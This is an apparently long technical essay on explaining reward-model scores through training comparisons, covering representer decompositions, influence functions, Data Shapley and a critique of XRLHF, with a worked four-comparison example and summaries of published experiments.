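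Yeh and colleagues studied classifiers, which compute a separate value for each class, so a training image can push a value up or down. They call images that push it up excitatory and those that push it down inhibitory. In one test, their network misclassified 15 of 181 antelope images, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12 mistakes. These four images showed antelopes with other animals and had labels such as zebra or elephant, so training on them had taught the network to lower the antelope value for images containing a small antelope.

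The gradient must be very close to zero for the decomposition to work. Suppose training in the small example stopped early, at a head of (0.4, 0.4). The target's score would be 1.6, but the formula's contributions would add up to 2.81. Yeh and colleagues therefore fine-tune the last layer with a more precise optimiser after ordinary training.

Many networks have no penalty on the last layer. For these, Yeh and colleagues add one and refit the layer to match the original network's outputs. For an image classifier, the refitted outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals, and the whole procedure took less than a minute.

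Accurate imitation doesn't guarantee the same explanation, however. For a reward model, the refitted coefficients would be

αᵢ = (pᵢ − qᵢ)/(λN),

where pᵢ is the original model's probability for the recorded choice and qᵢ is the copy's. As λ approaches zero in the small example, the copy approaches the original head, and the contributions approach 0.372, 0.609, 0.609 and 0.410. Comparison 4 now accounts for 20% of the score instead of 9%.

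The refitted coefficients measure how much the copy's predictions differ from the original model's, rather than how much the model's predictions differ from people's choices. For a given original model, the recorded choice no longer affects a comparison's contribution, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses the sign of both dᵢ and pᵢ − qᵢ. Refitted contributions are therefore a poor tool for finding wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on wrong labels by training a penalised model directly on the labels.

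### Objections and repairs

In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) object that the refitted decomposition explains the modified network instead of the original. When they varied the penalty's strength from 0.00001 to 0.1, the top three training images for the same test image changed.

The shares depend on the penalty's strength even without refitting. If the penalty in the small example is about a tenth as strong, at λ ≈ 0.0433, training produces the head (1, 1). Comparison 1's share then rises from 34% to 58%, while the convex weights stay the same. This dependence is reasonable if developers trained the model with that penalty, because the penalty is then part of how they built the head, but it is hard to justify if someone chose the penalty afterwards to produce an explanation.

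The decomposition also depends on the form of the penalty. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023) derive decompositions for other penalties in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*. One such penalty is on the absolute values of the head's entries. It sets many of them to zero, so the similarity between two items ignores the corresponding features. Another, the nuclear norm, applies to heads that are matrices. In that case more than one decomposition satisfies their theorem, and they suggest averaging the results.

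Sui and colleagues also found that different test images in the same class got nearly identical lists. In one figure, four test images share the same top three training images in the same order. Each training image's coefficient is the same for every target, so a few images with very large coefficients can dominate every list. This may partly explain why Yeh and colleagues found the same four images behind all 12 antelope mistakes. A reward model has only one output, so the same badly fitted comparisons could top the list for most high-scoring responses.

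Sui and colleagues' repair removes the added penalty. It moves the trained head a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then uses a first-order approximation to write the trained head as this nearby head plus a correction from each training example. The resulting lists of training examples differed between test images and hardly changed when the researchers varied the size of the step. But the method divides the nearby head equally among the training examples. Since that head is almost the same as the trained one, the equal shares make up nearly the whole score. Only the corrections affect the ranking, and these closely resemble estimates of each example's influence, meaning the effect of removing it from training.

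The decomposition is also limited to the final layer, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar address this by replacing the feature vector with the gradient of the output with respect to all the network's parameters. To test this, they deleted the training examples that each method rated as most harmful to a prediction, retrained, and measured how much the prediction rose. On a dataset of toxic comments, the average rise was 2.08 with all layers and 1.34 with the last layer alone. Crabbé and colleagues also call the theorem's assumptions restrictive, and report that their mixtures reconstruct predictions more precisely.

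### Adding up the whole training run

The decomposition at the optimum uses only the prediction errors left at the end of training. Another approach is to record every push that each comparison gives the head along the way. Suppose training uses plain gradient ascent on L(θ), with fixed features, step size η and no penalty. Each step adds (η/N) Σ σ(−marginᵢ) dᵢ to the head, so after any number of steps

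score = starting score + Σ cᵢ(dᵢ·φ*), where cᵢ = (η/N) × the sum of comparison i's prediction errors over all steps.

This is exact whenever training stops, even before convergence. The starting score is the target's score before training on any comparisons.

If we train the small example's head without a penalty, starting from zero and taking very small steps, it passes through (0.5, 0.5). Stopping there gives the same head as before but different contributions.

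| Comparison | Closest convex decomposition | Penalised optimum | Refitted copy, λ near zero | Training path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.672 | 0.372 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.577 | 0.609 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.577 | 0.609 | 0.530 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.410 | 0.499 |

Each column adds up to 2, apart from rounding. Comparison 4 contributes almost three times as much along the training path as at the penalised optimum. At the start, every prediction error is 0.5, so comparison 4 changes the head most because it has the longest difference vector. By the end, its error is only 0.018. The penalised optimum and the training path are both correct for their own training runs. Two developers could therefore train identical reward models but have different, equally accurate accounts of which comparisons produced them.

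Adding a penalty connects the two calculations. Each step then also multiplies the existing head by 1 − ηλ, so the effects of early updates gradually fade. If training converges, the accumulated coefficients converge to αᵢ = σ(−marginᵢ)/(λN), regardless of how training began.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends this idea to the whole network. As Madsen and colleagues explain, the ideal version adds up how much the loss on a test example changes at each step that uses a given training example. Applied to a reward model's score instead of a loss, the usual approximation is

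contributionᵢ ≈ Σ ηₜ σ(−marginᵢ) × (gᵢ⁺ − gᵢ⁻)·g*,

up to a constant for the batch size. Here gᵢ⁺, gᵢ⁻ and g* are the gradients of the scores of the preferred response, the rejected response and the target with respect to all the network's parameters. The sum runs over saved checkpoints instead of every step, and all the quantities in it change from one checkpoint to the next.

The sum of gradient dot products along the path is called a path kernel. With infinitely small steps, it accounts exactly for the change in the score, including the part due to changes in the features. But a comparison's contribution is no longer a fixed coefficient times a similarity. Both the comparison's error and its similarity to the target change during training, so its average error, weighted by that similarity, depends on which target we are explaining.

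Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar tested a compromise that adds up the errors during training but measures similarity only in the final network. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, deleting the examples it rated most harmful raised predictions by an average of 3.52, compared with 2.41 using only the final errors. They suggest that the final errors are less informative because the loss has flattened by then.

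Sui and colleagues object that gradients recorded during training depend on the order of the data and on the optimiser. If the aim is to explain how this model came to give this score, the explanation should include that dependence. Their practical objection, that people who use a finished model rarely have access to its training history, is harder to avoid.

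## What would the score be if a comparison had been absent?

One way to measure a comparison's effect on a score is to retrain the model without it and score the target again. The difference between the two scores is the leave-one-out change. In the small example, retraining without comparison 1 lowers the target's score by 0.262, from 2 to 1.738. The leave-one-out change describes what would have happened in a different training run, whereas the decompositions in earlier sections divide up the score from the actual run.

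Measuring how the score would change without each comparison takes one extra training run per comparison, or 44,800 runs for one of Liu and colleagues' datasets. Influence functions estimate all the changes from a single trained model. They come from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Suppose comparison i gets a small extra weight ε, so that training maximises

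L(θ) − (λ/2)|θ|² + ε log σ(θ·dᵢ).

The extra term pushes the head by ε σ(−marginᵢ) dᵢ, where σ(−marginᵢ) is again the prediction error. The head moves until the rest of the objective pushes back equally hard. The curvature matrix H describes how quickly that resistance grows as the head moves:

H = (1/N) Σ σ(marginⱼ) σ(−marginⱼ) dⱼdⱼᵀ + λI.

Here dⱼdⱼᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of dⱼ, and I is the identity matrix. For a small ε, the two forces balance when the head has moved by ε σ(−marginᵢ) H⁻¹dᵢ. Each comparison normally has a weight of 1/N, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N. The target's score then changes by about

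−(1/N) σ(−marginᵢ) φ*ᵀH⁻¹dᵢ.

The same derivation works for any quantity f that depends smoothly on the parameters. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, write the influence of comparison i on f as

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ),

where ∇f is the gradient of f and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the comparison's loss, the negative of its log-likelihood. If f is the target's score and only the head can change, ∇f is simply φ*. If f is the loss on a set of held-out comparisons, the formula estimates each training comparison's effect on the model's general accuracy.

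### The estimates in the small example

The curvature matrix has diagonal entries of 0.810 and off-diagonal entries of 0.292. Multiplying the target (2, 2) by the matrix's inverse gives (1.814, 1.814), whose dot product with d₁ is 4.353. Multiplying that by comparison 1's prediction error of 0.231 and dividing by four gives an estimated drop of 0.252. For the exact figures in the table, each of the three remaining comparisons keeps its weight of ¼, and λ stays the same.

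| Comparison removed | Estimated drop in score | Exact drop after retraining | Representer contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.262 | 0.672 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 0.287 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.287 | 0.577 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.174 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2 |

The estimated drops add up to only 0.75 because the other comparisons partly make up for a missing one. Without comparison 1, the head shrinks, the other margins fall and their prediction errors rise, so those comparisons contribute more to the head. If all four were missing, there would be no others to make up for them, so the head would be zero and the target would lose the full 2 points.

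Each estimated drop here is 37.5% of the comparison's representer contribution. The representer formula divides by the penalty alone, 0.413. The influence formula divides by the total curvature in the target's direction, 1.103, which also includes the curvature from the comparisons. The percentage is the same for every comparison only because the example is symmetric about the target's direction. For the response (5, 2), it ranges from 26% for comparison 3 to 45% for comparison 2.

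The estimates rank comparison 1 first, but retraining shows that removing comparison 2 or 3 lowers the score more. The formula keeps H fixed, but removing a comparison also removes its contribution to the curvature that H measures. Only comparisons 2 and 3 contribute curvature along the direction (1, −1), so the error is largest for them. Correcting for it gives 0.285, 0.305, 0.305 and 0.075, which are slightly too high but in the right order. The error is much smaller in a large dataset. For a head with 2,048 features and 44,800 comparisons, a comparison's own share of the curvature averages less than 2,048/44,800, or about 5%.

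Removing many comparisons at once brings the problem back. The estimates for comparisons 2 and 3 add up to 0.43, but training without both lowers the score by 0.59. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* points out that the approximation is only guaranteed for sufficiently small changes to the model. Removing all of one annotator's comparisons may change the model more than that.

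Even the exact answer depends on what "absent" means. If training averages over the three remaining comparisons, each weight rises from ¼ to ⅓ and the penalty matters less. Removing comparison 1 then lowers the score by only 0.08, and removing comparison 4 raises it by 0.16. This choice still matters with thousands of comparisons, because the tiny increases in the other weights can together affect the score as much as the missing comparison. Researchers who report leave-one-out changes should therefore say whether they kept the other weights fixed.

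### Approximations for large models

Min and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices. The gradient still has 42 million entries, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion, making it too large to store or invert directly.

Min and colleagues used DataInf, a method that replaces the inverse of an average of matrices with an average of inverses. Each of those inverses has a simple formula that needs only dot products between gradients. In the small example, with λ as its damping constant, DataInf gives drops of 0.554, 0.475, 0.475 and 0.143. These are more than twice the proper estimates, though the order is the same. In a less symmetric case, the order could change too. They acknowledge that they can't measure the error for a large language model because computing the exact influence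 is infeasible.

They also compressed each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB in a way that roughly preserves dot products. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. Plain DataInf took 28.8 hours.

Another option is to solve for H⁻¹∇f iteratively, without computing H in full. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) does this with the conjugate gradient method on the roughly 1.2 million LoRA parameters of a smaller model.

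A shortcut that needs less computation replaces H with the identity matrix, so influence becomes a dot product of two gradients. For a linear head, this makes the estimated drop proportional to the representer contribution. The estimate then no longer accounts for how other comparisons would compensate, which is what distinguishes the two methods.

*Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) keeps the calculation small by considering only the final linear layer. This cuts the number of parameters in the calculation from about 8 billion to about 4,096, but it treats the features as fixed.

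All these methods start from a derivation that assumes training has reached a well-defined optimum, but neural networks usually stop training before that. The LessWrong post *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out* cites experiments in which the estimates match leave-one-out changes well for linear regression but badly for neural networks. Leave-one-out changes in neural networks also vary with the randomness of training.

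### What studies of preference data have measured

Most work on preference data uses influence to find comparisons that help or harm a model in general. Min and colleagues used it to look for biased labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user. In each experiment, they estimated every comparison's influence on the reward model's loss over a validation set chosen to expose the bias. The length set had 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was helpful and short, and the sycophancy set had 171 in which it was helpful and objective.

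The method flags comparisons that would raise the validation loss if given more weight. For length bias, a randomly chosen comparison with a flipped label had an 80% chance of ranking as more harmful than an unflipped one. For sycophancy the chance was 71%, and other ranking methods reached about 60%. Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original dataset, without flipping any labels. Annotators judged that 47 of the 100 comparisons flagged most strongly by the length test were mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

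The result depends heavily on the validation set. It fell from 80% to 62% when Min and colleagues used one from a different dataset, HelpSteer2. Someone must therefore already suspect a bias and have suitable examples of the opposite behaviour, although as few as 50 were enough.

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob. Both judged responses by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. Bob labelled 8,218 comparisons for training and Alice labelled 432 for validation. The researchers used influence to sort Bob's comparisons into helpful and harmful ones, then adjusted his weights to separate the two groups. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. Real annotators would be harder to correct this way, since they may also disagree about how correct or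 coherent a response is.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tried to improve a reward model by deleting harmful comparisons. They used about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries from TL;DR and a model based on LLaMA-3.2-1B, and they averaged each comparison's influence on the loss across 100 validation pairs. Removing the worst 10% and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the comparisons, but the gain was not statistically significant. To save computation, they left out the posts being summarized. The model's scores could therefore reflect how well a summary read but not whether it was accurate, so many correct labels may have looked wrong from the summaries alone.

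Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also compared influence with the identity-matrix shortcut. The shortcut was better at finding the most helpful comparisons. Removing its top 30% reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left accuracy at about 56%. For harmful comparisons, the shortcut did about as well as random deletion. They suggest that curvature matters more for harmful comparisons, but this is tentative because it is based on one small dataset.

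Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, asked which comparisons caused changes in a language model's trustworthiness. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. On average, performance on a machine ethics test improved by 31%. Agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and leaks of private information rose by 12%.

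For the version with a separate reward model, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju paired answers from before and after training and used DataInf to estimate each comparison's influence on the reward model's loss over all the pairs. That loss depends on how much higher one answer scores than the other, so it is closer to explaining scores than a general accuracy measure is. But the evidence that the estimates are right is weak. They picked out comparisons they expected to be harmful, such as one whose preferred response says some stereotypes are well founded, and found that the influence scores mostly matched their expectations. They didn't remove the comparisons and retrain.

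Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that the comparisons with the highest influence are not the best ones to train on. They studied direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, using 5,000 comparisons for training, 3,000 for validation and 300 for testing. They computed each training comparison's influence on the validation loss with H replaced by the identity matrix, split the training comparisons into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately.

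| Third by influence | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | rises | falls below zero |
| Middle | falls steadily | rises |
| Highest | falls, then rises | keeps rising |

With the highest third, a few margins grew very large while many others shrank, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They therefore keep only the middle of the ranking, a rule they call the truncated influence function. Computing it took about 10 hours for a model with 1 billion parameters, so they developed substitutes that took about 5 minutes. Training on the 50–64% of the data that these substitutes selected raised the average win rate by 13.58% over training on all the data. The selections differed between models, so a comparison can help one model and harm another.

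These four studies all explain a loss over a set of examples rather than one response's score. Min and colleagues, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, and Zhang and colleagues use a validation set, and Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju use a whole evaluation set. The formula works equally well for a single score, but success at finding bad labels across a dataset doesn't show that it would find the right comparisons behind that score.

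### Do influential examples beat random ones?

If influence estimates are right, removing the most influential examples should change a model more than removing random ones. Studies of large language models have often failed to find this. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed consistently poorly in most of the settings they tested.

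In July 2026, Rosser and Lee described a similar result for OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 documents and ranked them by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. To rank them, they used influence functions, classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and a language model as a judge. Removing the top 10% or 25% and retraining generally did no better than removing random documents. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception.

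One possible reason is that the behaviours didn't come from particular documents. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced many of them, so Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned them earlier. But influence also did poorly in a test where they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random documents reduced the rate to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 ranked highest by influence reduced it to 12.2%. Removing the documents the judge selected reduced it to zero.

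Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared three ways of changing selected fine-tuning examples. For four open models, they ranked examples by their estimated effect on whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and deleted it, doubled its weight or rewrote its responses. Deleting and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses to encourage or discourage declining changed the behaviour as intended, and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

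They found the same pattern for refusing harmful requests. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples with the most helpful estimated influence on refusal gave 0.825, and deleting random ones gave 0.806. Rewriting the most helpful examples to discourage refusal gave 0.416, while rewriting random ones gave 0.631. So the examples selected by influence did matter, even though the influence estimates didn't predict the effect of deleting them.

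The small example suggests a reason for this difference. For a comparison, the equivalent of rewriting a response is swapping the preferred and rejected responses. Of the comparisons in the example, comparison 4 affects the target's score most when swapped and least when deleted. Deleting it lowers the score by only 0.07, because the model already fits it well and it has little remaining influence on training. Swapping its responses makes the model fit it very badly, and retraining then lowers the score by 1.83, compared with 0.82 for swapping those of comparison 1.

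Rosser and Lee and Luo and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, not reward models, so their results may not carry over. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did change a reward model by reweighting its comparisons. Their model, based on Gemma 2 9B, tended to favour long and heavily formatted responses. They collected many slightly altered copies of the trained model and measured how each comparison's loss varied with the benchmark losses across the copies. If copies that fit a comparison better also do better on the benchmark, giving that comparison more weight should improve benchmark performance. The method avoids inverting H, but it took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

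They used these measurements to calculate a new weight for each of 74,508 comparisons, then retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the benchmark's hard questions, where the better response is shorter or plainer. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, where style favours the better response, so overall accuracy barely changed. Weights based only on response length did far worse.

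The weights also helped explain a side effect, a fall of 44.1 percentage points in accuracy on easy questions that a model should answer but might wrongly refuse. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this fall to 2,112 comparisons in which people had preferred a response at least twice as long to a short refusal. Restoring those weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13.3 points. Because this result came from actual retraining, it is good evidence that changing those weights caused most of the fall.

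Their success is less of a contradiction than it seems, for two reasons. They changed every weight instead of deleting a small selection, and their calculation gave 5.3% of the comparisons negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. Swapping a comparison can do much more than deleting it, so the swapped comparisons may account for a large part of the effect. They measured the improvement on the same benchmark that defined the target, and accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

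### Averaging over every subset

Leave-one-out changes measure only what a comparison adds when all the others are present. Comparison 4 hardly matters by this measure, but a model trained on it alone gives the target a score of 1.05, more than a model trained on any other single comparison does. Data Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) accounts for both results.

Imagine adding the comparisons one at a time in a random order and retraining after each addition. Each comparison gets credit for the change in score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, write this as

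valueᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the size of the subset. The function v is the utility, a number that measures the model trained on a given subset. To explain one score, v can simply be the target's score. Keeping each comparison's weight at ¼ gives these results.

| Comparison | Score when trained on it alone | Drop when it is removed | Shapley value |
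|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.262 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.287 | 0.537 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.287 | 0.537 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.074 | 0.410 |
| Total | 4.15 | 0.91 | 2 |

The Shapley values add up to the score, like the terms of a decomposition, but calculating them requires retraining the reward model. Comparison 4 gets 21% of the credit by Shapley value and 9% in the representer decomposition.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only way to share out a total that meets four conditions:

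- The values add up to the utility of the full dataset minus that of the empty one.
- Two items that make the same difference to every subset get equal values.
- An item that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If the utility is the sum of two other utilities, each item's value is the sum of its values under those two.

The answer is therefore unique once someone has chosen a utility and a training method, but a different utility can change it. If v is the score of the response (3, 0) minus that of (0, 3), comparisons 1 and 4 get exactly zero, while comparison 2 gets 0.61 and comparison 3 gets −0.61. Tamine and colleagues likewise stress that a valuation depends on the chosen utility and isn't a property of the data itself.

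Computing exact values requires training on every non-empty subset of the comparisons. Four comparisons have 15 such subsets, but for 44,800 comparisons, the number of subsets has more than 13,000 digits. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders or value whole datasets instead of single comparisons.

Tamine and colleagues do the latter with only one training run per dataset, so nine datasets would take nine runs instead of 511. Their method trains a language model on one dataset after another by direct preference optimisation or a similar technique, which measures each response's change in log-probability from a reference model. If the latest model becomes the reference at each step, and every step reaches its exact optimum, each dataset adds the same change regardless of what came before. The effect of any combination is then the sum of the separate datasets' effects.

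These values describe a model trained in sequence, which can differ considerably from one trained on all the data together. When comparisons share one training run, each changes the model less once the others have raised its margin. In the small example, adding the scores from training on each comparison alone gives 4.15, more than twice the score from training on all four together.

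## In what sense are these explanations faithful, and how has that been tested?

Convex decompositions, representer contributions and Shapley values all divide the target's score of 2 among the four comparisons, but they disagree about the shares. Calling one of them faithful could mean any of these things:

- The terms add up to the score.
- The listed comparisons, with their weights, rebuild the target's feature vector.
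- Removing the listed comparisons and retraining changes the score as the explanation predicts.
- Acting on the explanation improves the model.

Credits can easily add up to the score without explaining it. For example, we could credit each of the four comparisons with 0.5. Rebuilding the feature vector is a much harder test, but every exact convex decomposition passes both tests, so neither helps us choose between these decompositions.

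The table shows what each method guarantees by construction.

| Explanation | Adds up to the score? | Rebuilds the feature vector? | Predicts the effect of removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex decomposition, target inside the hull | yes | yes | no |
| Convex decomposition, target outside the hull | with an error limited by the residual | only the nearest point of the hull | no |
| Representer decomposition | yes, at the exact optimum | no | no |
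| Influence | no | no | approximately, for small removals |
| Leave-one-out retraining | no | no | yes, for one comparison at a time |
| Shapley values | yes | no | only as an average over subsets |

None of them guarantees that acting on the explanation will improve anything. That takes an experiment.

### SimplEx's reconstruction tests

Crabbé and colleagues tested how well SimplEx rebuilds a network's feature vectors and outputs. They trained one network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using data from 35,700 American patients, and another to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both networks had 50 features in their last hidden layer. For each network, they drew a random corpus from the training data (100 patients for the first, 1,000 images for the second) and approximated each test case with K cases from that corpus.

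Tests of SimplEx measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect approximation, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative without limit for anything worse. Over ten runs, SimplEx came close to 1 for both feature vectors and outputs, and it stopped improving at about K = 5. Averaging the K nearest neighbours was less accurate, and got worse once K was large enough to include irrelevant cases.

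SimplEx had an advantage here because, unlike the nearest-neighbour methods, it picks its weights by minimising the same error that the test measures. The result does show that a small corpus can come very close to most test cases when there are 50 features, but it doesn't show that the chosen cases had any effect on the network.

The representer method did very badly, with an R² for the outputs of about −66 million on the cancer data and −7.2 on MNIST. The first figure means that a typical error was about 8,000 times the standard deviation of the true outputs. Crabbé and colleagues suggest this happened because they applied the formula to the corpus instead of the whole training set, and because training had probably not reached a point where the gradient is zero.

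Using a subset can still give the right answer on average, because they divided by the size of the corpus instead of the size of the training set. In the small example, applying the formula to two of the four comparisons gives a score between 1.50 and 2.50, depending on the pair, and the six possible pairs average 2. But the formula also divides by the penalty's strength, which was only 0.00001 for the cancer network, so it multiplies the average push by 50,000. Pushes in opposite directions nearly cancel over the full training set, but not among 100 random patients. The formula magnifies whatever is left over, and any failure to converge, by the same factor. For MNIST the factor was only 5, which fits the much smaller error.

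The training loss may be a third cause. As printed, it penalises the length of the parameter vector, whereas the theorem needs the squared length. The loss also sums the errors over the training set, while the formula assumes an average. This could just be loose notation, but if the code did the same, the formula would be wrong even with all the data and perfect convergence.

So the comparison wasn't a fair test of how well the representer method explains a trained network, although it does show that the method is a bad choice for someone who has only a sample of the training data. With the full training set and a properly converged last layer, the representer terms would reproduce the outputs by algebra. Both methods would then pass, and we couldn't use the test to decide which list of examples to believe.

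Crabbé and colleagues also tested whether the residual can detect examples unlike the corpus. They mixed 100 British patients with 100 American ones and sorted them by residual, which is their distance from the hull of an American corpus. Sorting this way identified the British patients more reliably than the nearest-neighbour methods. In a similar test with handwritten letters mixed among digits, the methods did about equally well.

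The choice of examples can change whether a prediction looks right, as it did for one British patient whom the network misclassified. Decomposing the prediction into American patients made it look sound, because the network had classified all of those similar patients correctly. It looked doubtful when decomposed into British patients instead, because the network had misclassified the most relevant one. The British patients were the better guide to whether the prediction was right, even though they weren't in the network's training data and so couldn't be removed from it.

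### How XRLHF acts on its explanations

Liu and colleagues tested XRLHF by using it to improve language models. They had 112,000 training samples for dialogue and 92,900 for summaries, and used 20% for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. They ran the reinforcement learning with PPO, the standard choice, and with ReMax, a simpler alternative. For each task, they set aside 500 prompts from the training data for validation.

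The language model answered the 500 validation prompts, and a separate, publicly available reward model scored the answers. People sorted 50 of the answers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and Liu and colleagues used this to set a threshold. Between 24% and 29% of the answers fell below it. XRLHF then selected training comparisons for each of these unsatisfactory answers, and the pooled comparisons went through two phases:

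1. **Reward unlearning.** Starting from the trained reward model, repeat the update θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the mean log-likelihood of the pooled comparisons and α is the step size.
2. **Policy fine-tuning.** Train the language model to get high scores from the altered reward model on the unsatisfactory prompts. Subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model on the satisfactory prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

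Liu and colleagues considered deleting the comparisons and retraining instead, but rejected this because retraining takes a lot of compute and a comparison that harms one answer may help others. The second phase therefore trains only on the unsatisfactory prompts.

They evaluated the results on prompts from the test set, which neither phase had used. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to the one the supervised model gave before reinforcement learning.

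| Model and task | PPO | PPO + XRLHF | ReMax | ReMax + XRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-1.3B, dialogue | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| pythia-2.8B, dialogue | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| pythia-2.8B, summaries | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The gains range from 4 to 13 percentage points. They were 6 to 13 points when the judges were the same reward models that had flagged the unsatisfactory answers. The improvement appeared with two algorithms, two tasks and two kinds of judge, so the whole procedure seems to produce better language models.

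### Does the improvement show that the explanations are right?

On the unsatisfactory prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new answers to the original model's in 73–81% of cases. Liu and colleagues write that this "validates the high fidelity of our explanation". They reason that if unlearning the selected comparisons leads to better answers, those comparisons must have caused the bad ones.

Their other results make this less convincing. They report win rates over all 500 validation prompts, with and without the KL penalty. If we assume the share of unsatisfactory answers was the same for PPO and ReMax, we can use it and these win rates to calculate the win rate on the satisfactory prompts.

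| GPT-4's preference for the new answers | Unsatisfactory prompts | Satisfactory prompts (calculated) | All 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the KL penalty | 73–81% | 67–74% | 69–75% |
| Without it | 84–92% | 13–29% | 32–46% |

With the KL penalty, the calculation suggests that the new model wins on about 70% of the satisfactory answers, although Liu and colleagues suspect that their method makes these answers slightly worse. The improvement is therefore nearly as large on prompts for which XRLHF explained nothing as on the others. A better reward model could cause this, but so could almost any useful further training.

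In the second row, dropping the penalty turns a clear overall improvement into a clear loss, even though XRLHF selects the same comparisons. Whether acting on an explanation gives a good result therefore depends heavily on how the fine-tuning is done.

There are several ways the gain could have come about even if the selected comparisons had nothing special to do with the bad answers.

The most obvious other explanation for the improvement is the fine-tuning itself. Liu and colleagues trained the new language model on the unsatisfactory validation prompts, then compared it on those same prompts with the original model, which had not trained on any of the 500 validation prompts. More training on those prompts might have helped even with the original reward model. The test-set results avoid this overlap, but the new model still benefits from extra training.

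Unlearning a random set of comparisons might also help. The reversed gradient is largest for comparisons that the model fits badly, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that these are often mislabeled. Unlearning a random sample from a noisy dataset could therefore undo the effect of a fair number of bad labels.

The way the unsatisfactory prompts were chosen could also account for some of the improvement. If the original answers in the comparison are the same ones that scored below the threshold, new answers would probably score higher even without training. If scores varied purely by chance, a new answer from the unchanged model would beat an answer from the lowest quarter 87.5% of the time. Real scores depend partly on the prompt, so the effect would be smaller. This selection effect also wouldn't explain the gains on the test set.

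The paper reports no control for the choice of comparisons. It compares the combination of selection, unlearning and fine-tuning only with PPO and ReMax without further training. The results are decent evidence that the combination works, but very weak evidence that XRLHF found the right comparisons.

### Unlearning in the small example

A small unlearning step of size η on a set S of comparisons lowers the target's score by

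η × the average over S of σ(−marginᵢ)(dᵢ·φ*),

if only the head changes. The table gives the fall for different sets.

| Comparisons unlearned | Why someone might choose them | Fall in score, as a multiple of η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearest neighbour | 1.11 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | the set XRLHF's algorithm returns | 1.01 |
| 2 and 3 | closest exact decomposition | 0.95 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | the whole dataset | 0.83 |
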